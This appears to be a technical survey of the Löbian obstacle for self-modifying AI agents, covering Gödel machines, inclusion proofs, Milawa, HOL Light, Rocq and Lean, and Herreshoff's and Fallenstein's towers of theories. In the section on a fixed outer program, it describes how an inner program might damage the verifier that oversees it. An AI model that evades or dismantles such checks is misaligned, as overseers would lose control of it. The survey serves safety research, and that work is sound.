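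Read literally, this requires the old verifier to accept every proof that the new one accepts. That is stricter than an inclusion proof, which requires only that the two systems have the same theorems. A verifier with the extra rule for A → C would fail because it accepts proofs that the old one rejects, even though it proves no new theorems. A successor that meets the requirement can improve only by checking proofs faster.

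An inclusion test avoids one problem that Yudkowsky raised in the same exchange. He considered a prover that uses Theory-1, which assumes that a weaker Theory-0 is consistent. This prover can write a provably consistent prover for Theory-0, but the new prover cannot approve any further rewrites. With inclusion proofs, the system need not get weaker at each step, because S passes its own test. If T's theorems all belong to S, and the next successor's theorems all belong to T, then the next successor's theorems all belong to S.

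Yudkowsky had several objections to his own proposal. The designers would have to hard-code the separate test and the connection between the verifier and the rest of the machine, so Schmidhuber could no longer claim that the machine can rewrite every part of itself. The new verifier would also have to contain the test for its own successors, so the old system would have to reason about a system that includes a copy of the test. Yudkowsky knew of no existing mathematics for this and warned that his informal argument might have a catastrophic flaw. He also thought it unclear how the machine would judge a new verifier superior, even after proving it admissible. The designers could require a proof that the new verifier takes fewer steps on every input, but they would have to hard-code that rule too.

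His deeper complaint was that an inclusion test could not help an AI "ponder the relative merit of intuitionistic versus classical mathematics". A parent that uses PA can prove that Heyting arithmetic, its intuitionistic version, proves nothing new, since PA just adds the law of excluded middle to the same axioms and rules. A parent that uses Heyting arithmetic would reject PA because PA proves new theorems. Which logic the machine may end up with therefore depends on the one it starts with, and the test doesn't assess which is better.

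The test can allow more successors if it covers only the kinds of sentence the successor acts on. ZFC + CH proves new theorems about sets but no arithmetical sentences that ZF doesn't prove. A parent that uses ZF can therefore approve a successor that uses ZFC + CH if the successor acts only on arithmetical theorems. PA and Heyting arithmetic likewise prove the same Π2 sentences, so for claims such as "the server eventually answers every request", it makes no difference which of the two an agent uses.

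### Choosing the axioms instead

Wei Dai thought a separate test was unnecessary. As Yudkowsky quotes him, the designers could build the utility function into the machine's initial axioms. They could choose the axioms so that the machine could prove that a new verifier raises expected utility only by proving that it accepts exactly the same proofs as the old one, but faster. The Gödel machine would then apply a single criterion throughout, as Schmidhuber intended.

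He admitted that this had drawbacks. The machine would miss any improvement it couldn't prove from its axioms. The axioms might also contain mistakes that the machine couldn't correct, such as a carelessly defined utility function. He did not see how anyone could safely define a utility function for a general AI.

Yudkowsky asked which axioms would do this. He could imagine proving that a shortcut always gives the same answer as a longer method. In chess, for example, alpha-beta search skips lines of play that cannot affect the result, and it provably gets the same result as a full search. It is harder to prove that a shortcut that sometimes fails is probably useful. Yudkowsky had never seen a formal system for expected utility, let alone one for reasoning about the expected utility of a theorem prover. Wei Dai's proposal is coherent but incomplete, because he did not give the axioms in the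 exchange.

Goertzel saw the missed improvements as a limitation of AI based on theorem proving, and suggested that an inconsistent system might avoid it, though at an obvious risk. Yudkowsky replied that proving more sentences helps only if the system tends to prove useful or true ones. An inconsistent system in ordinary logic proves every sentence, so its proofs give no reason to prefer one claim to another.

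### Why the agent cannot copy its decision rule

Suppose a parent has an inclusion proof for T and wants to show that handing over achieves its goal. Let W(b) be the statement that action b achieves the goal. The parent can reason that if T proves W(b), then S proves W(b). To conclude W(b), it still needs to know that S is sound for such claims.

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* proposes letting the parent assume that S is sound, since the parent relies on S whenever it acts. With this assumption and a proof that every theorem of T is also a theorem of S, the parent can approve a successor that acts on proofs in T.

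A later objection to Wei Dai's solution is that it lets the parent copy its theorem prover but not the decision rule that made the copying possible, because the approved successor acts without the assumption. Agents that assume only Con(S) have the same problem.

The objection holds for any assumption A that one can state in the language of S. Suppose an agent takes action b whenever S proves A → W(b). To approve a successor with the same rule, it must prove in S, for every b,

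A → (□(A → W(b)) → W(b)).

This leads to disaster:

1. Let b be an action that S proves will fail, such as cutting the lamp's cable. Then S proves that A → W(b) is equivalent to ¬A.
2. The required sentence therefore reduces to A → ¬□¬A.
3. The formula ¬□¬A states that S + A is consistent, so S + A proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, S + A is inconsistent, which means that S proves ¬A.
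5. S then proves A → W(b) for every b, and the agent may take any action at all, including cutting the cable.

An agent that can justify copying its rule in this way therefore has a worthless rule. The inclusion proof is still correct and still shows that the successor's prover is at least as reliable as the parent's. But an agent that acts only on proofs cannot use this comparison to prove that the successor will achieve the goal.

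### Assistants and delegates

How much this matters depends on whether the successor is an assistant, which sends every proof to the parent to act on, or a delegate, which acts on its own proofs without waiting for anyone to check them.

The parent needs no guarantee about an assistant's system. If the assistant sends a proof of W(b), the parent runs its old verifier and acts only if the verifier accepts the proof. Even if the assistant uses PA + ¬Con(PA) or an inconsistent system, the worst it can do is waste the parent's time. If the assistant works in a system T with a translator f, the parent can apply f to each proof and check the result, without needing a general proof that f works.

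The suggester that Fallenstein and Soares describe is an assistant inside a single agent. The agent can install a different suggester without proving anything about how the new one reasons, because the verifier still checks each proof. The difficulty arises only when the agent must approve a later verifier.

Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. As Schmidhuber notes, a brute-force search through all proofs in order of size takes time exponential in the size of the proof, while a verifier just checks each line. So an assistant can provide much of the benefit of a faster prover. This arrangement fails if the successor has to act where the parent can't reach it in time, or if the parent no longer exists. A Gödel machine that overwrites its verifier has created a delegate, because the old verifier can no longer check anything.

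An inclusion proof is enough if the delegate only has to be as reliable as the parent, because whenever the delegate proves that an action works, S proves it too. If the parent must prove that the handover will achieve its goal, it has to prove soundness for the sentences the delegate acts on. Löb's theorem rules this out in general when both use S.

### A fixed outer program

Another design keeps the verifier fixed. This outer program, M, contains the utility function and a description of the world, and searches through proofs. An inner program, O, controls the actions and at first does nothing. When M finds a proof that some other program O′ has higher expected utility than O, it replaces O with O′ and continues the search.

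The advantage is that M can make many ordinary improvements without approving a new verifier. If O′ presses a lever that M knows gives the maximum reward, M can prove this directly. M can also replace a slow sorting routine in O with a faster one that provably gives the same results, if it can show that acting sooner does no harm in this case. O can still become complicated or rewrite itself while the program stays fixed.

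But suppose O′ contains a fast theorem prover and acts on whatever it proves in S. O′ is then a delegate, and M, like any other parent, needs the soundness of S for claims O′ has not proved yet in order to prove that O′ will do well in general. M could instead make O′ an assistant by requiring it to submit each proof to the fixed verifier before acting, but the verifier's speed would then limit how fast O′ can act.

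If M and O run on computers in the world that O acts on, O might also damage or alter M, for example by dismantling its hardware for materials. M cannot rule this out using a description of the world that omits its own hardware. If the description includes that hardware, M has to reason about its own behavior after O has changed the world, which reintroduces self-reference. A fixed verifier is a sensible safeguard when its designers can protect it from the programs it approves, but M cannot assume it has that protection.

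### Does ordinary program verification already solve the problem?

Some critics familiar with program verification think this difficulty is unlikely to matter for real AI systems. Humans make plans that depend on their own future decisions without first proving their reasoning sound. Rice's theorem shows that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour, but engineers regularly prove facts about programs by restricting themselves to ones that are easy to analyse. An agent that designs its own successor can do the same.

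For instance, suppose the successor controls the water in a tank. The parent divides the possible water levels into a few ranges, such as low, middle, high and overflowing. It draws an arrow from one range to another if the controller could ever take the water directly from the first to the second. If no path of arrows leads from the present range to overflowing, the tank will never overflow. This holds even if some of the arrows describe changes that never happen. The parent can check for such a path with a finite search, and it doesn't have to assume that the controller's reasoning is sound.

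Those who think the difficulty is important agree that this works, and they don't consider it a serious loss if undecidability makes the parent reject some safe successors that it cannot prove safe. Their concern is that the parent cannot use the most natural argument for a successor that will make its own decisions on the basis of proofs. An AI might build a second AI, which builds a third, and so on up to the millionth. The first cannot inspect the millionth's code, which doesn't exist yet and may use principles that only the 999,999th understands. It needs a general argument that each AI builds only safe successors because it first proves them safe, and this requires soundness.

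They also doubt that ordinary human reasoning is reliable enough for a long series of changes. To keep the total risk below 1% over a billion changes, the average chance of a serious mistake per change must be about one in a hundred billion. They expect an AI to need something like formal proof for this. The critics answer that the argument is very abstract and lacks a concrete example of an AI that would run into the obstacle. They think some kind of reasoning closer to what humans do may be safe enough and unaffected by Löb's theorem.

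Program verification does seem to solve the problem when the parent can limit the successor's behaviour in advance. If the successor can choose among a hundred wirings for a lamp, the parent can check all hundred and needs no general claim about the successor's proofs. The parent cannot do this if the successor may invent wirings that nobody has thought of. It could forbid new wirings or require approval for each one, but it would then lose much of the benefit of delegating. The critics have a good case that many useful systems can work within such limits, but they have not shown how a parent could use these methods to approve a successor without such limits.

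### Shorter proofs of the same theorems

A successor that proves nothing new can still be much faster than its parent. Schmidhuber's initial proof searcher tries programs that generate proofs, and gives each one a share of the time based on its probability. With ten possible instructions, a particular program of twelve instructions has a probability of one in a trillion. The searcher may need about a trillion times as long to find the proof as that program would need on its own. A better searcher could remove most of this delay without changing the axioms.

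Proofs can also get shorter. Proving 1000 × 1000 = 1,000,000 directly from the axioms of Q takes about a million applications of the axioms for addition. A new verifier could do the multiplication on ordinary hardware and accept the equation in one line. Since Q proves every true equation of this kind, the new verifier has no new theorems. An inclusion proof has to show that the multiplication program is correct, but only once.

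Repeating such improvements never produces a new theorem. If PA is consistent and a parent that uses PA accepts successors only with correct inclusion proofs, none of its descendants will prove Goodstein's theorem, however fast they become.

The restriction also rules out some very short proofs of old theorems. Let S be a consistent system that contains Q, and let φ be a sentence that S neither proves nor refutes. Some theorems of S have far shorter proofs in S + φ, and no computable function limits how much shorter they can be:

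1. Suppose a program could take the length of any proof in S + φ of a theorem of S and compute an upper limit for the length of that theorem's shortest proof in S.
2. For any sentence θ, S + φ has a short proof of φ ∨ θ, which follows at once from φ.
3. S proves φ ∨ θ exactly when S + ¬φ proves θ.
4. By searching all proofs in S up to the computed limit, a program could therefore decide whether S + ¬φ proves θ.
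5. But S + ¬φ is consistent and contains Q, and no program can decide which sentences such a theory proves.

An assistant that uses S + φ may find one of these short proofs, but the parent's verifier will not accept it. The shortest proof in S may be too long for any computer to write down. To use the short proof, the parent would have to accept φ, and an inclusion proof cannot justify accepting φ.

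## How do working proof checkers accept a replacement?

Jared Davis built a theorem prover, Milawa, that replaces its own proof checker ten times as it starts up. It accepts each new checker based on an inclusion proof. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, explain that the replacements are meant to shorten proofs. The first checker accepts only proofs written out in full, and these soon become too long to build.

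Milawa's logic describes recursive functions on whole numbers, symbols and pairs, and it allows induction on the ordinals below ε₀. Nearly every function definable in it is also a Lisp program. A proof checker is such a function, so Milawa can both prove theorems about a checker and run it.

### The switch command

Milawa's kernel, the part that has to be right, is 1,700 lines of Lisp. About 800 of them define the original checker, C₁. The rest is a loop that handles four commands, which prove a theorem, define a recursive function, define a function that stands in for "there is", or switch to a new checker. Before switching to a checker C, the user must prove what Davis calls the fidelity claim:

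for every x that C accepts as a proof, there is a p with the same conclusion that C₁ accepts as a proof.

The claim covers every list of axioms, so it still applies when later definitions add new ones. The current checker has to accept the proof of the claim, but the claim is always about C₁. For instance, when Milawa moves from level 5 to level 6, the level 5 checker verifies a proof that C₁ can prove everything level 6 can.

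The kernel doesn't check whether the new checker is better, so it would accept even one that rejected every proof. Yudkowsky's worry that a new verifier would have to contain the test for its own successors doesn't arise, because the loop that contains the test never changes. But this also means that Milawa cannot rewrite every part of itself.

The fidelity claim is about a function in the logic, but the kernel afterwards runs a Lisp program. To keep the two in agreement, whenever a user defines a function, the kernel adds the definition to the logic as an axiom and gives the same definition to Lisp to compile. It also does not let anyone redefine the kernel's own functions.

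### Ten replacements

The level 2 checker adds 26 rules, one of which derives B ∨ A from A ∨ B. C₁ does not have this rule, but it can reach the same conclusion in three lines:

1. A ∨ B, which is given.
2. ¬A ∨ A, an instance of an axiom scheme.
3. B ∨ A, by the cut rule, which derives B ∨ C from A ∨ B and ¬A ∨ C. Here C is A.

Davis wrote a function that takes any proof of A ∨ B and returns the longer proof of B ∨ A. He proved that the output is a well-formed proof with the right conclusion and that C₁ accepts it. The fidelity claim only requires that a suitable p exists, but functions like this one construct it.

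Milawa's rewriter, which simplifies formulas by replacing terms with equal ones, was harder to verify. Davis wrote a slow version that records its main steps in enough detail to expand them into a full proof. He then proved that a fast version, which records nothing, always computes the same result. The later checkers run the fast version.

The proof for level 2 alone takes 4,188 theorems and 1.7 GB, though about 80% of its definitions and theorems are general groundwork. Going straight from level 1 to level 11 would have required a proof too large to construct, so Davis added intermediate levels, each of which makes the next level's proof manageable. Altogether, the files contain 13,563 theorems and 2,081 definitions and take up 8.4 GB.

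Davis and Myreen measured the effect on a single theorem, that Milawa's procedure for evaluating expressions is correct, by building its proof at each level:

| Level | What the level adds | Size of proof (million pairs) | Time to check (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The basic rules of the logic | Construction failed after using 25 GB | – |
| 2 | Rules for "not" and "or" | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 4 | Groundwork for splitting into cases | 1,117 | 2,816 |
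| 7 | Full case splitting | 222 | 1,874 |
| 9 | Rewriting without conditions | 129 | 440 |
| 11 | All remaining proof methods | 27 | 163 |

These figures are relevant to the choice between an assistant and a delegate. Many provers use an assistant, whose output a small checker then checks. But at level 1, Davis and Myreen could not even build the proof to be checked. Milawa's new checkers, which are delegates, make it practical to prove such theorems.

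None of this makes the logic more trustworthy. If C₁'s logic were inconsistent, it would prove every fidelity claim, and the kernel would accept any checker.

### A soundness proof from outside

Davis and Magnus Myreen therefore verified Milawa in a separate prover, HOL4, which uses higher-order logic. They proved that every theorem of Milawa's logic is true, that the kernel's code follows the logic, and that Jitawa, a Lisp system of 8,200 machine instructions they wrote for the purpose, runs the code correctly. Together, these results prove that for any input, Milawa either stops with an error message or prints only true theorems.

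The soundness proof for Milawa's logic is an outright proof in a base theory, higher-order logic, which is stronger than Milawa's logic. The most interesting step was showing that Milawa's induction rule is sound, which requires that every descending sequence of ordinals below ε₀ is finite. Someone else had already proved that fact in HOL4.

The result also supports the switches, because the soundness of Milawa's logic guarantees that fidelity claims proved in it are true. Consistency alone would not guarantee this, since the claims are Π2 sentences.

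A program that always stopped with an error message would also satisfy the combined theorem. To show that Milawa is not such a program, Davis and Myreen ran all ten replacements on Jitawa, which took five days. The whole project took about four person-years and turned up two minor bugs that careful readers of the kernel had missed. Davis and Myreen don't see how anyone could have used either bug to prove something false.

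### A harmless rule that the test would reject

Nuprl, another prover, has a rule that derives P from a theorem stating that P is provable. In the mailing list post *Reflection Principles and Proof Speed-up*, hendrik (2007) asked why the rule doesn't let the system prove its own consistency, which would make it inconsistent.

A rule like this, added to an ordinary theory T, applies only after T has proved □P, so it doesn't provide the implication □P → P that Löb's theorem is about. If T is Σ1-sound, P is already a theorem of T whenever T proves □P, so the rule adds no theorems. If T is PA + ¬Con(PA), T proves □⊥, so the rule lets T derive ⊥.

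But even a Σ1-sound T cannot prove that the rule adds nothing:

1. An inclusion proof would show in T that □□⊥ → □⊥, since the rule derives ⊥ from □⊥.
2. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove □⊥, which states that T is inconsistent.
3. A Σ1-sound theory does not prove this, because it is a false Σ1 sentence.

A checker with this rule would therefore fail a test like Milawa's, even though it would be safe. Unlike every rule Davis added, this one cannot be mechanically translated into basic steps.

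### HOL Light and the axiom of infinity

The proof in HOL4 moves the question to higher-order logic, or HOL. Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, studied a related prover whose kernel is only about 400 lines of code in the language OCaml. He carried out the verification in HOL Light itself. Gödel's theorem rules out a proof in HOL that HOL is consistent, so Harrison proved two results close to it:

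- HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.
- HOL with an additional axiom, I, proves that HOL is consistent.

HOL sorts objects into types. It starts with a type of the two truth values and a type of "individuals", and for any two types it has the type of functions from one to the other. The axiom of infinity makes the type of individuals infinite. Without it, a model needs only one individual. Each basic type, and each function type built from the basic types, is then finite, and all of them fit inside one infinite set, which full HOL provides.

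With the axiom, the types include the sets of individuals, the sets of those sets, and so on, each larger than the last. A model needs a collection larger than all of these, and HOL cannot prove that one exists. Axiom I supplies it by asserting that there is an uncountable size ι such that 2^κ is smaller than ι whenever κ is smaller than ι. Ordinary set theory proves that such a size exists, so axiom I is a far weaker assumption than the existence of an inaccessible cardinal.

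The first result is useful even though nobody wants a prover without infinite sets. Harrison was mainly worried about programming errors, and almost all the implementation bugs in HOL provers had involved renaming variables. Such a bug leads to a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity.

For example, HOL allows two variables with the same name if they have different types. A function can therefore take a truth value x and return a different variable x of some unspecified type α, ignoring its argument. If one replaces α with the type of truth values without renaming either variable, the two variables become one, and the function now returns its argument. The kernel has to rename a variable to prevent this, and Harrison proved its renaming method correct.

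An unknown bug in HOL Light could have let through a false proof that HOL Light has no bugs. Harrison thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had ever noticed would happen to show up in this proof. HOL Light can also export its proofs to Isabelle/HOL, a prover with a different internal design. Rechecking them there is a good safeguard against programming errors, but a weaker one against errors in the logic, because the two logics are similar.

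Harrison verified a model of the kernel that left out the rules for definitions and simplified some features of OCaml. In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues added these rules. They also produced a version of the kernel in CakeML, a programming language with a verified implementation, and proved that this version follows the rules of the logic. For full HOL, their soundness theorem still assumes a universe of sets that HOL cannot prove to exist.

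### From truth in a model to truth

The soundness theorem for HOL does not by itself give a parent the soundness schema that it needs to approve a delegate. It shows only that whatever HOL proves is true in every model of HOL, where the numbers and lists that a sentence φ mentions may be sets of some unfamiliar kind. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, supplied the missing link. They distinguish outer HOL, in which they reason, from inner HOL, the copy they reason about. Their method has four steps:

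1. Assume in outer HOL that there is a type large enough to serve as a universe of sets. They reduce this to the assumption that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists.
2. Inside this universe, build a model of inner HOL in which each outer object that φ involves has its own counterpart.
3. Work through φ from its smallest parts upwards, proving for each part that its meaning in the model is the counterpart of its ordinary meaning. For the term "the successor of x", this means proving that the model assigns it the counterpart of x + 1.
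4. If inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true in the model by the soundness theorem, and so φ holds in outer HOL by step 3.

In the earlier example with a ZF parent and a PA successor, the parent did the same thing when it proved that φ is true in ω if and only if φ. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote a program that does this automatically, including for user-defined functions and types. The program has to produce a new proof for each φ, because HOL cannot define truth for all its own sentences at once. They did not verify the program, but HOL4's kernel checks every proof it produces, so a mistake in the program could make a proof fail but could not by itself create a false theorem.

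The method doesn't apply to sentences about the universe of sets, or to axioms that a user has added, since these may be false. The main restriction is that outer HOL assumes a large cardinal that inner HOL does not have, so inner HOL cannot repeat the argument about a further copy of itself. With n + 1 inaccessible cardinals, outer HOL can accept proofs that use n, which is the familiar descent in strength. Fallenstein and Kumar also implemented model polymorphism, which is meant to let a self-replacing system use this kind of reasoning repeatedly. It assumes an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals.

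### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, asked for reviews of this paper while considering a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Fallenstein worked. *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains one review by an outside expert and two by Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

The outside reviewer was impressed and knew of no earlier general-purpose prover that could support such reasoning to any chosen depth. The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project. But the paper was motivated by self-updating software and did not verify any. It also appeared to lack a program, defined within HOL, that could check a proof of inner HOL, and a self-updating system would need one.

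This second criticism points to the main difference from Milawa, which can reason about its checker, run it and replace it, but never proves that its theorems are true. Fallenstein and Kumar can pass from "φ is provable" to φ, but they have no new checker to install. To approve a delegate by proving that its actions succeed, a parent would need both the step from provability to φ and a new checker it can install.

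Both internal advisers doubted that the problem would matter for AI. One expected that it would not affect reasoners that use probabilities and judge their own reliability by the kinds of evidence people use, but still considered the paper a meaningful step and about as promising as other safety research. The other expected AI systems to rely mostly on heuristics and rated the work less promising than usual. If theorem-proving agents did matter, this adviser thought there were easier solutions, such as adding enough reflection axioms for any finite number of successors, or letting an agent improve separate modules that each have to keep a fairly weak property.

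Soares (2016) replied for MIRI in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. He agreed with the outside reviewer's overview and reported that Kumar was leading a follow-on project, which was going slowly because HOL itself needed more development. MIRI had tried a modular approach and found it did not help. Finite towers helped "in a sense", but he did not think they addressed the underlying problem.

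Soares also agreed that a principled form of probabilistic reasoning would probably avoid the difficulty, and he did not expect practical AI systems to be theorem provers. He wanted to encourage program verification researchers to develop tools for systems that change themselves. He also argued that a heuristic probably won't work well if it approximates a method that doesn't work. This is a reasonable motive for research, but it doesn't answer the advisers' doubt about whether real systems will meet this obstacle.

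### Rocq and Lean

Two widely used provers, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean, are based on type theories much stronger than Milawa's logic. In the MetaRocq project, Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote a checker for a large part of Rocq's language. They proved in Rocq that it accepts exactly what a formal specification of the language allows, and published the full account in 2025. To show that the checker always finishes, they assume strong normalisation, the principle that every computation with a well-typed expression ends. This principle implies that the type theory is consistent, so Rocq cannot prove it for its own full theory unless that theory is inconsistent. The checker also leaves out some features, including Rocq's module system.

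Mario Carneiro showed in 2019 that Lean's type theory is consistent if and only if ZFC is consistent together with axioms that provide n inaccessible cardinals for every whole number n. Nobody has an absolute proof that either theory is consistent. He later wrote Lean4Lean, a complete checker for Lean 4 in Lean itself. It can check all of Lean's main mathematical library and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official checker. When he presented it in 2024, he had only begun to prove that it follows the type theory.

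Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, but the list does not measure how much one has to trust. Lean would list no axioms for a fully constructive proof that PA is consistent, because the strength that proof uses is built into the type theory.

### What remains outside the proofs

Davis and Myreen took their verification closer to the hardware than most, and they acknowledge the remaining grounds for doubt. Their theorem is about a mathematical model of part of the x86 instruction set. They tested the model against real processors, but the processor that runs Milawa may still behave differently. Milawa also relies on the operating system to keep other programs out of its memory, and on unverified C routines to read its input and write its output.

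Davis and Myreen verified Jitawa's compiler, parser and printer, and proved that no user-defined function can make Milawa falsely print that it has proved a theorem. But HOL4, which checked the compiler's verification, runs on a compiler and runtime system that nobody had verified to the same standard. What a printed theorem tells the reader also depends on its definitions. If someone defines "sorted" wrongly, Milawa may correctly prove that a program's output is "sorted" when the output is not in order. The soundness theorem depends in the same way on its definition of truth. Davis and Myreen reply that a small checker that reads finished proofs has most of these weaknesses too, since it also needs a processor, an operating system and a correct account of the logic.

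The decision to switch also comes from outside the checker. Davis chose inclusion as the test, and decided what to add at each level after measuring which steps made the proofs longest. The kernel changes its checker only when its input contains the command to do so. Proving that MetaRocq's checker is correct doesn't install it in Rocq, and Rocq's maintainers have to decide whether the switch is worth the missing features and any loss of speed. An agent that replaced its own checker would have to make such decisions itself, and none of these systems contains a rule for making them.

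## Can an agent trust a successor as strong as itself?

Milawa can keep replacing its checker because it only compares what checkers accept and never has to prove that their theorems are true. An agent that approves delegates has to prove that the delegates' theorems are true. Towers of theories can supply such proofs, but each handover moves to a weaker theory until none is left. Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Nik Weaver each proposed a way to avoid running out of theories.

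Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had four aims for an agent that reasons about itself:

- **Unending trust.** Each agent can approve a successor, with no limit on the number of handovers, and the system never falls below some fixed strength.
- **Coherent general belief.** If the agent proves that it can prove A(n) for every number n, it can conclude that A(n) holds for every n.
- **Trust in oneself.** If the agent proves that a proof of A exists, it can act on A without writing the proof out, since the proof may be astronomically long.
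- **Equal trust in inner and outer provers.** If another machine that uses the same system reports a proof of A, the agent can treat the report like a proof of its own.

Löb's theorem rules out the last two aims if the agent has to derive A from "A is provable". Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* shows that the second is also impossible as it stands. Let S be a consistent formal system that contains PA, and let A(g) state that g does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S. S can prove that, for every g, it proves A(g). If g does not code such a proof, S can verify this by computation, and if g does code one, S is inconsistent and proves everything. A system that met the second aim would conclude that A(g) holds for every g, which is Con(S). So at most a weaker version of the three aims is possible.

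### Theories that vouch for the next one

Herreshoff's idea was an infinite list of theories D₀, D₁, D₂, … in which each vouches for the next. In the simplest version, Dₙ is PA together with the soundness schema for Dₙ₊₁:

Prov_Dₙ₊₁(⌜φ⌝) → φ, for every sentence φ.

The theories can be defined this way even though each definition refers to the next and there is no last theory to start from. The substitution that produces Gödel's sentence G can also produce one formula that describes the axioms of all these theories at once. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents a proof by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that such a definition has only one solution, in the sense that if two lists of theories both provably fit it, PA proves that they have the same theorems.

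Unfortunately, the theories that fit the simple version are all inconsistent. Let χ be the sentence "every Dₙ is inconsistent", and reason in PA:

1. Suppose PA proves χ. Every Dₙ contains PA, so every Dₙ proves that Dₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
2. Every Dₙ also proves that Dₙ₊₁ is consistent, by the schema for 0 = 1.
3. So every Dₙ is inconsistent, which is what χ states.

PA therefore proves that if χ is provable, then χ. By Löb's theorem PA proves χ, and since PA is sound, χ is true. Stiennon gives a shorter proof. A list of theories that each prove every sentence fits the definition, so by uniqueness it is the only list that does. Adding truth predicates doesn't help either. *Waterfall Truth Predicates* shows that an infinite chain of them, each of which applies to sentences containing the later ones, leads back to the simple version.

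Herreshoff's repair was to make the trust conditional. Let ψ(n) state that no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF. Dₙ is now PA together with

ψ(n) → (Prov_Dₙ₊₁(⌜φ⌝) → φ), for every sentence φ,

and the corresponding uniform version. If ZF is consistent, the condition never gets in an agent's way. For any particular n, PA can check the numbers up to n one at a time and so prove ψ(n). An agent that uses Dₙ then has the whole soundness schema for Dₙ₊₁, and can approve a delegate that uses Dₙ₊₁.

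The proof of inconsistency no longer works, because PA cannot prove step 2 for all n at once. It can prove ψ(n) for each particular n, but it cannot rule out that ψ fails for some larger n, and where ψ fails, the extra axioms of Dₙ have no effect.

### Why the conditional theories are consistent

ZF proves that D₀ is consistent, although ZF cannot prove its own consistency. Working in ZF, first suppose that ZF is inconsistent, and let m be the smallest code of a ZF proof of a contradiction.

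1. PA can verify that ψ(m) is false, so Dₘ has the same theorems as PA.
2. Dₘ₋₁ is then PA plus the soundness schema for PA, Dₘ₋₂ is PA plus the schema for Dₘ₋₁, and so on. After m steps this reaches D₀.
3. ZF proves that every theorem of PA is true in ω. If every theorem of one of these theories is true, then so is every theorem of the theory that vouches for it. So every theorem of D₀ is true, and D₀ is consistent.

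ZF therefore proves ¬Con(ZF) → Con(D₀). Now suppose, again in ZF, that D₀ is inconsistent.

4. By the implication just proved, ZF is consistent.
5. ZF can verify the contradiction in D₀ by computation, so ZF proves ¬Con(D₀). Since ZF also proves the implication, it proves Con(ZF).
6. By Gödel's second theorem, ZF is then inconsistent, which contradicts step 4.

So D₀ is consistent, and so are the later theories, because D₀ proves everything they prove. ZF proves Con(D₀) outright, so PRA proves Con(ZF) → Con(D₀). Anyone who thinks ZF is consistent can therefore accept that D₀ is, even if they doubt that infinite sets exist.

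### What the descent costs

If ZF is consistent, D₀ is unsound, because it proves that ZF is inconsistent. To see this, let Eₙ be Dₙ plus the axiom Con(ZF).

1. Eₙ proves ψ(n), so it has the soundness schema for Dₙ₊₁.
2. If Dₙ₊₁ proved ¬Con(ZF), then by the schema ¬Con(ZF) would hold, which contradicts the added axiom. So Eₙ proves that Dₙ₊₁ does not prove ¬Con(ZF), which means that Eₙ₊₁ is consistent.
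3. PA can show this for every n at once, since every Eₙ has Con(ZF) as an axiom. The argument that refuted the simple version now shows that every Eₙ is inconsistent.
4. In particular, D₀ + Con(ZF) is inconsistent, so D₀ proves ¬Con(ZF).

An agent that uses D₀ will therefore conclude that ψ fails at some point. The agent at that point has only PA, so the D₀ agent expects the series of handovers to end there. If ZF is consistent, this never happens.

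For some goals, the false expectation does no harm. D₀ is consistent, so if it proves that a controller never opens both valves, the controller never does. The expectation does cause harm if the goal is to press a button at some time, no matter when. Each agent trusts its successor's proofs, so the procrastination paradox returns and no agent ever presses the button. There is no last agent, but the agent at D₀ can prove that there will be one, and can offer this as a reason not to worry, since a last agent would have no successor to rely on and would have to press the button itself.

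Replacing ψ with another condition would not make the theories sound. Suppose a program lists theories that contain PA, each proving the soundness schema for the next, and let δ be the sentence that the list has this property. Then δ is true, but nearly the same argument, with δ in place of Con(ZF), shows that every theory on the list proves ¬δ. Since δ is a Π2 sentence ("for every n and φ there is a proof …"), ¬δ is Σ2, so none of the theories is Σ2-sound. This fits the theorem Łełyk and Walsh start from, which rules out such lists of Σ2-sound theories.

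An agent at D₀ would move to D₁, even though D₀ proves everything D₁ does and more, because it can approve a delegate that uses D₁ but not one that uses D₀. Consistency strength still falls at every handover, because D₀ proves Con(D₁). It never falls as far as PA, though, and using a stronger base theory than PA would let the successors keep more.

### A sound version for "never" claims

Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes a more modest list that he and Paul Christiano worked out at a research workshop in December 2013. Fₙ is PA with a single extra axiom:

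ψ(n) → Con(Fₙ₊₁).

(The note uses ZFC instead of ZF, and its condition concerns only the number n, but neither difference affects the argument.) The consistency proof for D₀ also works for F₀ and the rest of the list. This time soundness follows as well, because the only axiom Fₙ adds to PA states that Fₙ₊₁ is consistent under a certain condition, and this is true since Fₙ₊₁ is consistent. So ZF proves that everything these theories prove about whole numbers is true.

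F₀ does not prove that ZF is inconsistent. The argument that the D theories prove this used the soundness schema for the Σ1 sentence ¬Con(ZF). Fₙ can rely only on its successor's consistency, which guarantees only that the successor's Π1 theorems are true. An agent whose goal is Π1 can therefore use the F theories for unlimited handovers. Fallenstein's example is "do not destroy the world", assuming a calculation can determine whether the world has been destroyed before any given time.

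The F theories get weaker at each step, since each proves the next consistent. Logicians often compare theories by their proof-theoretic ordinals, and by this measure the F theories are all equally strong from some point on. Each F theory contains the next, so the ordinals can only fall or stay the same along the list, and a sequence of ordinals cannot keep falling forever. Fallenstein conjectured that they all equal PA's ordinal, the ε₀ of Gentzen's proof, but had not had time to check.

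### An agent that is part of its world

Fallenstein and Soares combined this result with a model of an agent that is part of the environment it reasons about. The agent makes one observation and takes one action, which determines both what it does in the outside world and which program it will run next.

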